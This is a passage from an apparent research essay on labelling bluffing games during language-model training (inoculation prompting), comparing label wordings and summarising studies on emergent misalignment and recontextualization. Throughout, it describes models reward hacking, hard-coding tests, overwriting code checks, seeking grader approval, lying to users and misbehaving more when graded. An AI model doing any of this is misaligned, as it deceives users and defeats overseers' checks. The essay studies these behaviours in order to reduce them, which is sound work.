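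The results were less favourable for datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When the wording varied, the prompts lost all of their protective effect on insecure code and most of it on reward hacking. Even switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing lowered measured misalignment, so some of what looks like inoculation comes only from the difference between the two prompts. In the Spanish and capitals set-up, however, irrelevant prompts did not suppress the habits and even helped them generalise. The researchers concluded that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is real inoculation, and conditionalization adds an amount that varies from case to case. They used fairly weak models and one run per condition, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

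They also noticed that some inoculation prompts call for exactly the behavior in the training data. A model told to give harmful medical advice already produces something close to the training answers, so it learns almost nothing from them, good or bad. A game label is less prone to this problem because a model with permission to bluff still has plenty to learn about how to win at Werewolf. But what it learns could still include a general readiness to lie.

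A developer has two reasons to care whether a label is only a cue. First, conditionalization affects useful habits along with harmful ones. If the developer trains on games to improve mathematical reasoning, a label that keeps everything inside the game defeats the purpose. Second, the model can still bluff, and text resembling the label may prompt it to do so.

### A worked example

The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses log-odds, which turn a probability p into

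log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so that 50% becomes 0, rarer behaviour is negative and more common behaviour is positive. Suppose the log-odds of bluffing are b when the label is absent and b + w when it is present. Here b is the model's general tendency to bluff and w is the extra push from the label. Before training, b = −4, which is a probability of 1.8%. Training continues until the model bluffs in 95% of game episodes:

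ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Without a label, b has to rise all the way from −4 to 2.94. The same b applies in ordinary conversation, so bluffing reaches 95% there too.

Now add a meaningless label, such as the sentence about Venus. It has no effect at first, so w = 0 and the total still has to rise by 6.94. Both b and w contribute to every labelled episode, and if they learn at the same speed, each takes half:

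b = −4 + 3.47 = −0.53

w = 0 + 3.47 = 3.47

Together they give 2.94, as required. Without the label only b remains, and log-odds of −0.53 correspond to about 37%.

Finally, take a label that permits bluffing and that the model already acts on. Suppose w starts at 5, so that labelled episodes begin at −4 + 5 = +1, or 73%. The total now has to rise by only 1.94:

b = −4 + 0.97 = −3.03

w = 5 + 0.97 = 5.97

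Unlabelled bluffing ends at about 5%. The fall from 95% to 37% comes entirely from conditionalization, and the further fall to 5% comes from the head start. The head start is why researchers sometimes choose inoculation prompts by elicitation strength, meaning how often a prompt produces the behaviour before training. If what bluffing implies about the Assistant changed, a smaller share of the training would fall on b. If a tenth of the 1.94 fell on b instead of half, unlabelled bluffing would end near 2%.

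Even 5% may be too much, since it means bluffing in roughly one unlabelled conversation in 22, compared with one in 56 before training. Contrast examples, which are unlabelled training examples where the model does the task honestly, would lower the rate. Only b is active in these examples, and a lie is the wrong answer, so training on them lowers b. Labelled episodes still need a total of 2.94, so w has to rise by the same amount. If b falls to −5, unlabelled bluffing is 0.7% and w ends at 7.94. This works even for the sentence about Venus, because a model can only get both kinds of example right by relying on the label.

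In a related approach, Zhao and colleagues penalized changes during training to how the model responded as a chosen reference persona. In this example, the penalty would hold b in place. During reinforcement learning, it cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, without losing the gains in accuracy. A developer could combine such a penalty with a game label.

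The example leaves out a great deal. A real model has far more than two adjustable quantities, a good player doesn't bluff at a fixed rate, and the equal split is only an assumption. Tan and colleagues' nonsense string barely reduced misalignment from insecure code, so it must have absorbed much less than half of the change. The irrelevant prompts that suppressed a habit completely must have absorbed more.

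Another test by Zhao and colleagues shows why it is better to keep b low during training than to correct it afterwards. They trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests brought the rate down only to 26.2%. An instruction to be honest with customers may likewise remove only part of a bluffing habit that has become general.

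### A broader habit of seeking reward

Even if a label kept bluffing entirely inside the game, a model might still learn to work out what will score well and do that, because every competitive game rewards whatever wins. Telling the model that lies are allowed in Werewolf doesn't discourage this habit. It might then lie to a customer because it expects a sale to score well, even if it doesn't see the conversation as a game.

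In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

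The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became much more responsive to its supposed grader after explicit training in reward hacking, with the average shift rising from 33 points to 86.

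Højmark and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on bluffing games, because following the grader scores well in many kinds of task, which gives training many opportunities to reinforce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same argument about any pattern of thought that applies widely. Suppose a training mix has 20 kinds of task. If bluffing adds 1 point of reward in two of them, and thinking about the grader adds a quarter of a point in all 20, then bluffing gains 2 points across the mix and thinking about the grader gains 5.

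Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant even if they start out very rare. If real training works the same way, a developer who adds hundreds of game variants to improve general reasoning could also be strengthening reward-seeking, however carefully each variant is labelled.

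A habit can spread in this way without causing success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average into the trait's covariance with success and any changes that occur as the trait passes from one generation to the next. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers only, and tracked features of its internal activity that the reward did not measure. The equation accurately described how those features changed. In Werewolf, a habit of thinking about the score could grow simply because the model tends to think about the score in the games it wins.

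The reply to this objection is that a game label targets only one behaviour. Mathematics and coding tasks also reward whatever scores well, so leaving out the games, or leaving them unlabelled, would not remove the pressure to seek reward. Compared with leaving the same games unlabelled, the label might even help a little, because the developers have then said that they want the bluff. Without it, a model that starts out honest earns reward for overriding its honesty, and so practises putting the score ahead of what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues think inoculation prompting can partly reduce reward-seeking by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards. But closing that gap also makes reward-seeking harder to see. In a labelled game, a model that bluffs because the rules allow it makes the same moves as one that bluffs only for the score, so both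 earn the same reward.

It is still uncertain how common reward-seeking is. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempted replication doesn't settle the question, and the different result may be due to differences in how the two models were trained.

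The habit may also be limited to tasks that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on its most flawed environments. The model cheated on benchmarks, but it behaved no worse than the normal version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it misbehaved on those tests too. A shop that gives its assistant a sales target may be giving it a similar cue, and a label about the rules of Werewolf would not remove that cue.

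## Writing the label and deciding how specific to make it

A developer has to word the label without knowing which explanation of how it might work is right. Different explanations support different wordings, with a blunt order to lie at one extreme and a description of rules that an honest player could follow at the other.

### Six wordings for one episode

In the unlabelled Werewolf prompt from earlier, the model is Player 4, Player 6 is the other werewolf and their side "must survive". The developer could leave the prompt as it is or add one of these labels, all invented for illustration.

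| Wording | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| Game name | This is a game of Werewolf. |
| General permission | This is a game of Werewolf, and its rules allow players to lie. |
| Limited permission | This is a game of Werewolf, and every player has the rules. Until the game ends, you may lie in the group chat to Players 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 about your role, the events of the night and whom you suspect. Always tell the truth to the user and to the operator running the game. |
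| Request | This is a game of Werewolf. Lie to the villagers about your role. |
| Deceptive identity | You are a liar. |

Without a label, nothing in the prompt permits lying, although "werewolves" and "vote" are strong hints. A model that falsely claims to be the Seer has decided for itself that survival justifies lying, and a win reinforces that decision.

If the label gives only the game's name, the model has to rely on what it has read about the rules. Such a label suggests that the assistant is playing rather than scheming, but it fails if the game is obscure or the developer has changed the rules. It also doesn't rule out tactics like threatening to leak someone's private messages, since a player who does this is still, in a sense, playing Werewolf.

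General permission to lie makes lying a legal move, so a lie reveals little about the player's character. But the permission doesn't specify whom the model may deceive. If a user watching the game asks who the werewolves are, a false answer arguably falls within it.

Limited permission closes that gap by naming the opponents, the channel, the subjects and the end point. It implies an assistant that can bluff while keeping track of whom it owes the truth. Restricting lies to the group chat also means the permission doesn't cover the model's written reasoning, which developers may want to read. The weakness is that the model can ignore any clause that never affects the reward, such as a sentence about users when no user speaks during training. A longer label also contains more phrases that could later act as cues.

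A label that asks the model to lie makes lying a way of following instructions, which may help if the model would otherwise be reluctant to lie. But it also implies that the assistant lies when told to, which is a bad lesson for a model that may later work for a shop whose prompt tells it to call every used battery new. The request is also poor advice for winning, because a werewolf often does better by telling the truth or keeping quiet, so the model would sometimes earn more reward by disobeying the label.

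The deceptive identity permits lies to everyone and doesn't mention a game. It might teach the model that the assistant is a liar, or the model might attribute the lying to a separate character, as Tan and colleagues suggest for their "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. A role tied to the game, such as "Play the part of Player 4, a werewolf who deceives the village," seems safer. A little evidence suggests that role-play wording is also easier for a model to act on. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to elicit harmful advice often failed on the untrained model, perhaps because it refused. Of ten rewordings, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best. A developer could put a milder version of this wording before the limited permission.

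### Poker, Diplomacy and negotiation

The limited permission has to change with the kind of deception a game rewards. For poker in which the players can talk, a label might read:

> This is a hand of Kuhn poker, and both players have the rules. Until the hand ends, you may bet on a weak card and say false things about your card in the table chat. Always tell the user and the operator the truth about your card and the result.

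A label for Diplomacy needs to permit breaking promises as well as making false statements. It also needs to limit what those promises can be about, because a player could offer an ally something outside the game.

> This is a game of Diplomacy, and all seven players know that agreements are not binding. Until the game ends, you may mislead the other six about your plans in private messages, and you may break promises about moves. Make no threats or promises about anything outside the game. Always tell the user and the operator what you actually intend.

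Negotiation calls for the strictest label, because it is closest to work an assistant might really do.

> This is a practice sale with a simulated seller, and no money or goods change hands. You may keep your budget private and open with an offer below what you would pay. Do not state a false budget or invent facts about the product or other sellers. Tell the user and the operator the truth about every offer.

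The prohibition in this label needs support from the reward. In the buying task described earlier, a false claim about the budget that lowers the price from $45 to $35 is worth 0.5. A check that catches half of such claims would then need a penalty P satisfying

0.5 × P > 0.5

so P has to exceed 1. With a smaller penalty, training would reward the model for breaking its own label, and the models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade returned to prohibited tactics under that kind of pressure. If the developer can't build such a check, it may be better to drop the task than to print a prohibition that the reward contradicts.

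### Evidence from supervised training

Nobody has compared these six wordings on a bluffing game. The most detailed study of prompt wording is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In each of four settings, they fine-tuned small models on data that taught a useful skill together with an unwanted habit, and tried several prompts that requested the habit. They also tested whether prompts that elicited the habit more strongly before training were better at keeping it from spreading.

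| Skill in the training data | Unwanted habit | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Hard-coding answers to the visible test | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

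Developers can measure elicitation strength without training a model, but it doesn't reliably identify the best prompt. In two of the settings, its correlation with protection was 0.57, so it explained only about 32% of the variance between prompts. In the divisor task, three prompts produced a lot of agreement with wrong answers but still protected poorly. Every prompt in that task that produced no extra agreement failed, so the measure is more useful for rejecting drafts than for ranking the good ones.

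The coding figure comes from Mixtral, which already followed instructions. No prompt got Qwen 2, a base model without instruction training, to hard-code any solutions, so the measure could not rank the prompts. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't good at following instructions. Yet with two of the four prompts, Qwen 2 solved more problems correctly after training only on hard-coded solutions than it had before. A developer who tests a label on a base model could therefore reject a good one.

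Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Prompts asking for praise made the trained model praise users less but did not make it less likely to agree with their mistakes. In the restaurant task, prompts that identified exactly which reviews would receive higher scores worked better than vaguer ones. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply reduced harassment more than asking for a harassing one. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation tool did not help.

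The result on praise suggests that a game label can be too narrow. Praise and agreement occurred together in the training answers, yet permission for one did not cover the other. In the Werewolf training that He and colleagues studied, outright falsehoods fell while accusations against players known to be innocent doubled. A label that only permits lying about roles could therefore miss the deception that training strengthens most, so the limited permission above also mentions whom the model suspects.

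Inoculation prompts also had side effects. Two of six models became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, and one of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied more with harmful requests in general. In preliminary tests, longer training seemed to weaken the protection in the coding and Reddit settings. In early experiments, models lost less skill when the instruction was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that operators normally control.

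Two other experiments support describing the behaviour clearly. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested prompts of three strengths on 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strong version cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait did better than placebo prompts.

In the experiment closest to a limited permission, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure coding answers, each with an odd string of characters in the user's message, and 6,000 secure answers without the string. The string became a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts did little to stop this. The prompt became effective once it restricted the malice to messages with an unusual token, which it didn't have to identify, and described the assistant as honest otherwise. The limited permission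 has the same structure, since it allows deception under one condition and requires honesty the rest of the time.

More complicated behaviours may need more detailed labels. Arun Jose trained models on realistic reward hacks, in which the code made what looked like a sincere attempt but quietly hard-coded the tests in case the attempt failed. A short prompt requesting reward hacks made little difference to the wider misalignment. The only prompt that removed it was a version of the long instruction used to generate the data, including a worked example. It is unclear whether this prompt worked because of its detail or just its length, and a prompt like that may also reduce how much the model learns overall.

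Bluffing in Werewolf includes false claims, insinuation, feigned confusion and well-timed silence. A model has read many accounts of the game, so the name may already convey most of these tactics. For an unfamiliar game, it could be worth adding a short description of the expected tactics or an example of a permitted bluff.

### Permitting, requesting and teaching in advance

A developer might hope to avoid labels by teaching the model beforehand that bluffing in games is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a similar idea with reward hacking. Unlike the studies above, they used reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to hack to pass. Some runs added one of two instructions to the prompt. In others, the model first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as invented magazine articles,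 that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

One of the two instructions was close to a permission. It began "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully" and presented the task description as merely a guide. The other was close to a request for the model to hack whenever it could, on the grounds that this would help the developers understand their environments. It included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

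Models trained with these instructions still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never hacked. Models that trained on the documents and then learned to hack had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than models that learned to hack without the documents or an instruction (0.25 to 0.36).

Some of the difference arose before any hacking, because the documents alone made the model misbehave in a scenario about disrupting a monitoring system. Excluding that scenario, reinforcement learning raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134, from 0.298 to 0.432, and the ordinary model's score by 0.033.

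The document-trained model seemed to have accepted the message. It described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacked solutions. A developer therefore learns little about how bluffing practice will affect a model by asking it whether bluffing in Werewolf is fair play, even if it gives a sensible answer.

The failure may not carry over fully to games. Jose and Stastny think their documents failed because the model already linked hacking with bad character. When other documents taught it a new link, between hacking and judging actions by their consequences, the effects of later training did follow that link. Most writing about poker already treats bluffing as fair, so documents saying so may have less to override, but they may also be unnecessary.

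The instruction about passing the grading script worked unreliably on the document-trained model. The request did better, but it also gave a reason for hacking and called it aligned, so the experiment can't show which part helped or whether requests work better than permissions. A game label can include a reason without ordering anyone to lie, as in "Bluffing is part of this game, and the other players expect it." Jose and Stastny note that another group, working with similar environments and different models, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

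### What permission does during play

Some experiments have varied permission to lie in games without any training. They show how much a label changes behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini compete for resources and attack one another. Each copy could announce its next attack, and the researchers compared the announcement with what the copy then did. Announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed lying. Some of these may have been changes of plan rather than lies, since a copy could call off an announced attack if the situation changed.

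In the log-odds of the earlier worked example, this increase is

ln(0.65 / 0.35) − ln(0.44 / 0.56) = 0.62 − (−0.24) = 0.86

The worked example assumed that a good label would add 5. That figure isn't fully comparable with the 0.86, because the agents without permission were already playing a competitive game. The 0.86 is roughly what a sentence of permission adds to a recognisable game, which suggests the game itself may produce much of the bluffing.

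Permission increased some kinds of lies more than others. Announcing one target and attacking another rose from 17% of announcements to 34%, which accounts for most of the overall increase. Promising peace and then attacking stayed rare, at about 0.4% to 2%, so the general permission apparently did little to encourage it. A Diplomacy label may therefore have to mention broken promises explicitly if the developer wants the model to break promises before training.

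In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models competed for contracts from a simulated client. With no instruction about deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. With permission to deceive, the range was 90% to 98%. The share of turns containing deception rose more clearly, from 40% to 66% for DeepSeek. So when a model already deceives in nearly every episode, a developer can measure elicitation strength better by the share of turns that contain deception.

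The extra lies didn't help the models win. In multi-round bidding, the reported win rate fell with permission in six of seven pairings and didn't change in the seventh. In training, a label like this could at first produce many clumsy lies that lose, and reinforcement learning would then select the lies that work. But a client choosing a contractor, like the voters in the campaign task, has not agreed to a game, so the bidding task needs a redesign rather than a label.

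The theme of a game can change how a model plays, even when the rules stay the same. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same hidden-role game under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Before each mission, players chose to cooperate or secretly sabotage the group. Claude 3.7 cooperated 76% of the time in the fantasy version and 100% in the hospital. Qwen2.5 cooperated only 12% of the time in the fantasy version, compared with 78% on average.

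Nine of the 12 models cooperated less in the fantasy version than they did on average, which suggests that obvious make-believe often makes deception easier to elicit. The other three cooperated more in the fantasy version, including Gemma3-27B, which cooperated in 85% of fantasy missions and 53% overall. A developer therefore can't assume that "this is a game" will have the same effect on every model.

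Game scholars use the term "magic circle" for a space where players suspend ordinary social rules. Olson and colleagues chose realistic themes for LieCraft because they worried that models would recognise such a space and behave in ways that reveal little about real deployments. A developer using a game label wants that separation between behaviour in games and behaviour elsewhere. But LieCraft didn't train the models, so it can't show whether the separation would last through thousands of rewarded bluffs.

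### How broad to make the label

A label that always reads "This is a game of Werewolf" may tie bluffing to the word "Werewolf". The model might then lie to a customer who asks whether a Werewolf card set is complete, and the label wouldn't help with bluffs in Avalon. A label that reads "This is a simulation" is too broad, because people also use simulations in ordinary work. Accountants simulate bad years, nurses practise on simulated patients, and engineers run software in simulated environments. If training has linked simulations with permission to lie, the model might invent figures for the accountant or treat a real person as simulated.

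Avoiding ordinary words doesn't solve this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) made up a word for a quarantine mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehaved in that mode and behaved well outside it. They then trained it to give risky advice with the word in the system prompt. Once they removed the word, the model gave misaligned answers to new requests for advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that received the same system prompts but not the documents.

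Even so, ordinary inoculation prompts worked better against risky advice. Containment was also incomplete, since prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts increased misalignment even without the invented word. Documents about other kinds of misconduct, such as deception and self-preservation, also helped contain risky advice. So the model extended the special mode to behaviour beyond the examples in its documents, and it might extend a permission to bluff in the same way.

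You also can't reliably judge how broad a label is by reading it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), models trained on harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original prompt restored. When the researchers tried many other prompts, a prompt's similarity in meaning to the original only partly predicted whether it brought the misalignment back, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 for two sizes of model. For a different habit, writing in capitals, the correlations were slightly negative.

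Similarity in the model's internal activity just before it answered was a better guide, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. After a trial run, a developer could compare the activity the label produces with the activity typical work prompts produce, and look more closely at any prompts whose activity is unexpectedly similar to the label's.

It seems best for the label to permit bluffing only under the conditions that make it fair: the other players know the rules, the deception stays in the game's channel, and it stops when the game ends. These conditions hold in Werewolf and Diplomacy, but not in an accountant's forecast. The developer can then vary everything else. Four phrasings for each of four clauses give 4⁴ = 256 versions of the label, and no phrase has to appear in all of them.

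*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) used the same kind of rewording in the controls described earlier. If rewording removes a game label's protection, as it did for insecure code, the developer at least learns that the model was relying on the phrase rather than the permission it gives.

Stating the conditions may work only if the training examples also give the model a reason to check them. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added a clause to an inoculation prompt that limited the unwanted behaviour to cases where a particular password was present. They also included good answers under the same prompt without the clause, and good answers under the clause with a wrong password. In all six set-ups, even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the behaviour than the correct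 one. The password without the rest of the prompt also produced little of it, so the models had learned to look for both the password and the prompt.

A Werewolf version would include labelled episodes in which one condition fails. After the last vote, the operator might ask Player 4 which of its statements were false, and the reward would depend on an honest answer. In another, a user might ask for a summary halfway through. The model would see the full permission in its prompt while practising honesty with people the permission doesn't cover.

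Villagers can probably have the same label as werewolves, even though they lie less. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put the inoculation prompt on some examples of good behaviour, the bad behaviour became no more common under other prompts and less common under the inoculation prompt itself. Giving villagers the game label could similarly weaken its association with lying.

### Whether the label has to be true

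False prompts can work, as the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt did. In Tan and colleagues' trigger experiment, more accurate descriptions of the behaviour in the training data worked better, but no experiment has compared a true game label with a false one.

Keeping the label true is still useful in practice, because the developer will want the model to believe other statements in its prompts, including statements about when a task is real. If training regularly describes real customers as players in a game, the model has a reason to doubt later claims about who it is dealing with.

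Even an ordinary game takes some care to label truthfully. In self-play, the other players are copies of the same model, so saying that everyone "has accepted the rules" overstates what happened. "Every player has the rules" is accurate as long as each copy's prompt includes them. "No money or goods change hands" is true of a simulated sale but becomes false if the developer later connects the environment to a real marketplace. If human testers join the games, the label should mention them, and the developer should make sure they know about the bluffing.

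If a true label elicits less bluffing than a false one, the developer could add a reason or a role before resorting to a false description. For example, the prompt could include "You are playing a werewolf," which is true inside the game, instead of the false "You are a liar."

### Choosing between drafts

The advice so far has very uneven support.

| Advice | Where researchers have tested it | How far it applies to game labels |
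|---|---|---|
| Describe the behaviour that training will produce | Supervised training on code, reviews and sycophantic answers | Probably applies, though nobody has tried it with bluffing |
| Prefer wordings that elicit the behaviour before training | Four supervised settings, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 | Useful for rejecting weak drafts |
| Put the permission in the prompt instead of relying on earlier documents | Reinforcement learning on reward hacking, with one model | Plausible, but people already see bluffing as fair in many games |
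| Reword the label across episodes | Supervised training, where it sometimes reduced protection | Worth comparing with a fixed label |
| State a condition and train on cases where it fails | Supervised training with passwords | Plausible, but conditions about people and channels are harder to recognise than a password |
| Name the opponents, the channel and the end of the game | Not tested | Inference |
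| Require honesty towards the user and operator | Not tested as part of a game label | Inference |
| Keep the label true | Not tested against a false game label | Inference |

The developer should judge a game label both by its elicitation strength and by how many lies the model tells to people the permission doesn't cover. The developer can count these lies before any training by testing each draft label on the same Werewolf positions, with a question from the user inserted.

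Suppose the request produces lies to opponents in 90% of positions and lies to the user in 15%. General permission produces 70% and 12%, and limited permission 64% and 1%. In this invented example, the request is the best option if we judge only by how much bluffing each one elicits. Limited permission starts with less bluffing but produces far fewer lies to the user, and reinforcement learning can increase the bluffing later.

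The second count needs a large sample. In 200 questions, a 1% rate is only two lies, too few to distinguish reliably from a 3% rate. A developer who wants to compare two careful drafts would need a few thousand questions, which still takes much less compute than training a model on each draft.

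## Using the label during reinforcement learning

The finished label has to be in the prompt of every bluffing episode, both while the model plays and while the algorithm trains it on that play, and it has to stay out of everything else. Neither rule is hard to follow, but a training program can break one without anyone noticing, and one such mistake could be worse than having no label.

### One round of training

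Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. With labelled Werewolf, a round would go like this:

1. The program writes each player's prompt, which contains the label, the player's role and the state of the game. The model gets a new prompt at every turn, so the label has to appear in all of them. A program that deletes old text to make room in a long game must not delete the label.
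2. The current model plays the game from the same starting position 16 times.
3. The rules decide who won. The score doesn't depend on the label.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each result. If the werewolves win 6 of the 16 games, the average is 0.375, so a win counts for 0.625 and a loss for −0.375. The algorithm then makes the winners' speeches more probable, and the losers' less probable, *given the labelled prompt*.
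5. The program leaves the label out of customer conversations and other assistant tasks in the same run, and the developer leaves it out at deployment.

Step 4 directly trains only what the model does after a labelled prompt. This training can also change how the model answers a customer as a side effect, because the same weights produce both behaviors.

### The label changes what the model tries

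During reinforcement learning, the model generates the games it trains on rather than learning from a fixed set of fine-tuning examples, so the label affects how often those games contain a bluff.

Suppose a model bluffs in 2% of unlabelled games and 64% of labelled ones. The chance that a group of 16 unlabelled games contains any bluff is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28%

so in most groups the algorithm has no bluff to reward. With the label, more than 99.9% of groups contain both bluffing and honest play. If bluffing wins more often, the labelled model will learn it sooner.

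Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found something similar with reward hacking in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a small open model, Olmo-7B, six times on coding tasks with exploitable tests, changing only an instruction about hacking between runs. All six models learned to hack, and those whose instructions favoured hacking learned fastest.

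Faster learning is a drawback if the model would otherwise never have discovered bluffing. In social deduction games, it probably would have discovered it anyway. In He and colleagues' experiment, players with something to hide were already saying things they knew to be false in a fifth of their speeches before training.

Alex Mallen argues in a post on the Alignment Forum that prompting the behaviour during training also helps to contain it. If a well-behaved model hacks a test, it probably does so because it was prompted to. Rewarding the hack may then mostly strengthen the connection between the prompt and hacking, which has little effect once the prompt is gone. In supervised training, the model doesn't produce the examples itself, and the prompt may not account for everything in them. For instance, prompting the model to hack tests doesn't stop it from learning insults that happen to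 appear in the same transcripts.

Mallen's argument could explain why a general prompt was enough in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. Their study covered only supervised training, and Anthropic's post about it left reinforcement learning to future work. If Mallen is right, a game label doesn't have to list every trick a werewolf might discover. But the argument seems strongest early in training. After thousands of rewarded bluffs, a model may bluff partly from habit, and then the label explains less of its behavior.

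Dubiński and colleagues found some experimental support using supervised training that they brought closer to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt asking for wrong answers. After training on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time with that prompt present, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

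Written reasoning also helped. In another test, the prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly "as if playing a game", which is unusually close to a game label. Under this prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers produced without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the answers that followed it. The researchers suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it repeats the innocent explanation just before each wrong answer. A model playing a werewolf may supply the same kind of explanation when it reasons "the rules let me claim to be the Seer" before making the claim.

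### Recontextualization

Another method, recontextualization, has the model generate answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then updates the weights as if the model had been answering a more permissive prompt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025) gives the example of generating answers with "be honest to the user" and training on them with "lie to the user". Honest answers then teach the model to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie, and if an answer is dishonest, the model at least learns to associate the lie with a prompt that asked for one.

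In one of their experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using a reward based on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Undetected lies earned the most reward, then the truth, then detected lies. Recontextualized models lied to users less than models with ordinary training and did better on a measure that gave no credit for lies. This worked whether the researchers discouraged lying during generation, encouraged it during the update, or did both.

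Azarbal and colleagues later found that, in this experiment, swapping the prompts interacted with GRPO's limit on the size of updates and restrained training in a way they hadn't intended. This may explain part of that benefit. The abstract of the 2026 conference version lists four behaviours that the method reduced, including sycophancy and overwriting the functions that check a model's code, but it doesn't list evading a lie detector.

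The method also has drawbacks. With a better detector that caught 95% of lies, Azarbal and colleagues found that ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. In the sycophancy experiment, the model followed 57.6% of precise instructions after ordinary training and about 55.5% after recontextualization, probably because the update repeatedly pairs an instruction to misbehave with an answer that ignores it.

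Researchers disagree about whether recontextualization is safer than leaving the same prompt in place. In one test, Azarbal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 answers to each task, then fine-tuned the model on the answers that scored best on a flawed measure. Recontextualization made the model exploit the measure less, whereas using the same prompt for generation and training made it exploit the measure more, even when that prompt encouraged exploitation, as an inoculation prompt would.

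Mallen warns about rewarding the bad behaviour that still occurs under a discouraging prompt. A model that cheats after being told not to did so without encouragement from the permissive prompt, so there is less reason to expect training to tie the cheating to that prompt. Its reasoning may also be worse, and a thought like "I was told to be honest, but a lie will win" is bad to reward whatever prompt the program adds afterwards. An advantage of recontextualization is that a model told to behave well will usually produce less bad behaviour to reward. Mallen suggests combining the methods by generating under the discouraging prompt and discarding any answer that would have been unlikely under the permissive one.

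For bluffing games the choice is easier, because the developer wants the bluffs. Telling werewolves to be honest would remove much of what the model is supposed to learn from the game, so the game label should be present during both play and the update. Recontextualization works better for deception that the label forbids. In the price negotiation, the model could play under a label that says "Do not state a false budget", and the update could use the same label without that sentence. The model would then practise being honest about its budget without a reminder.

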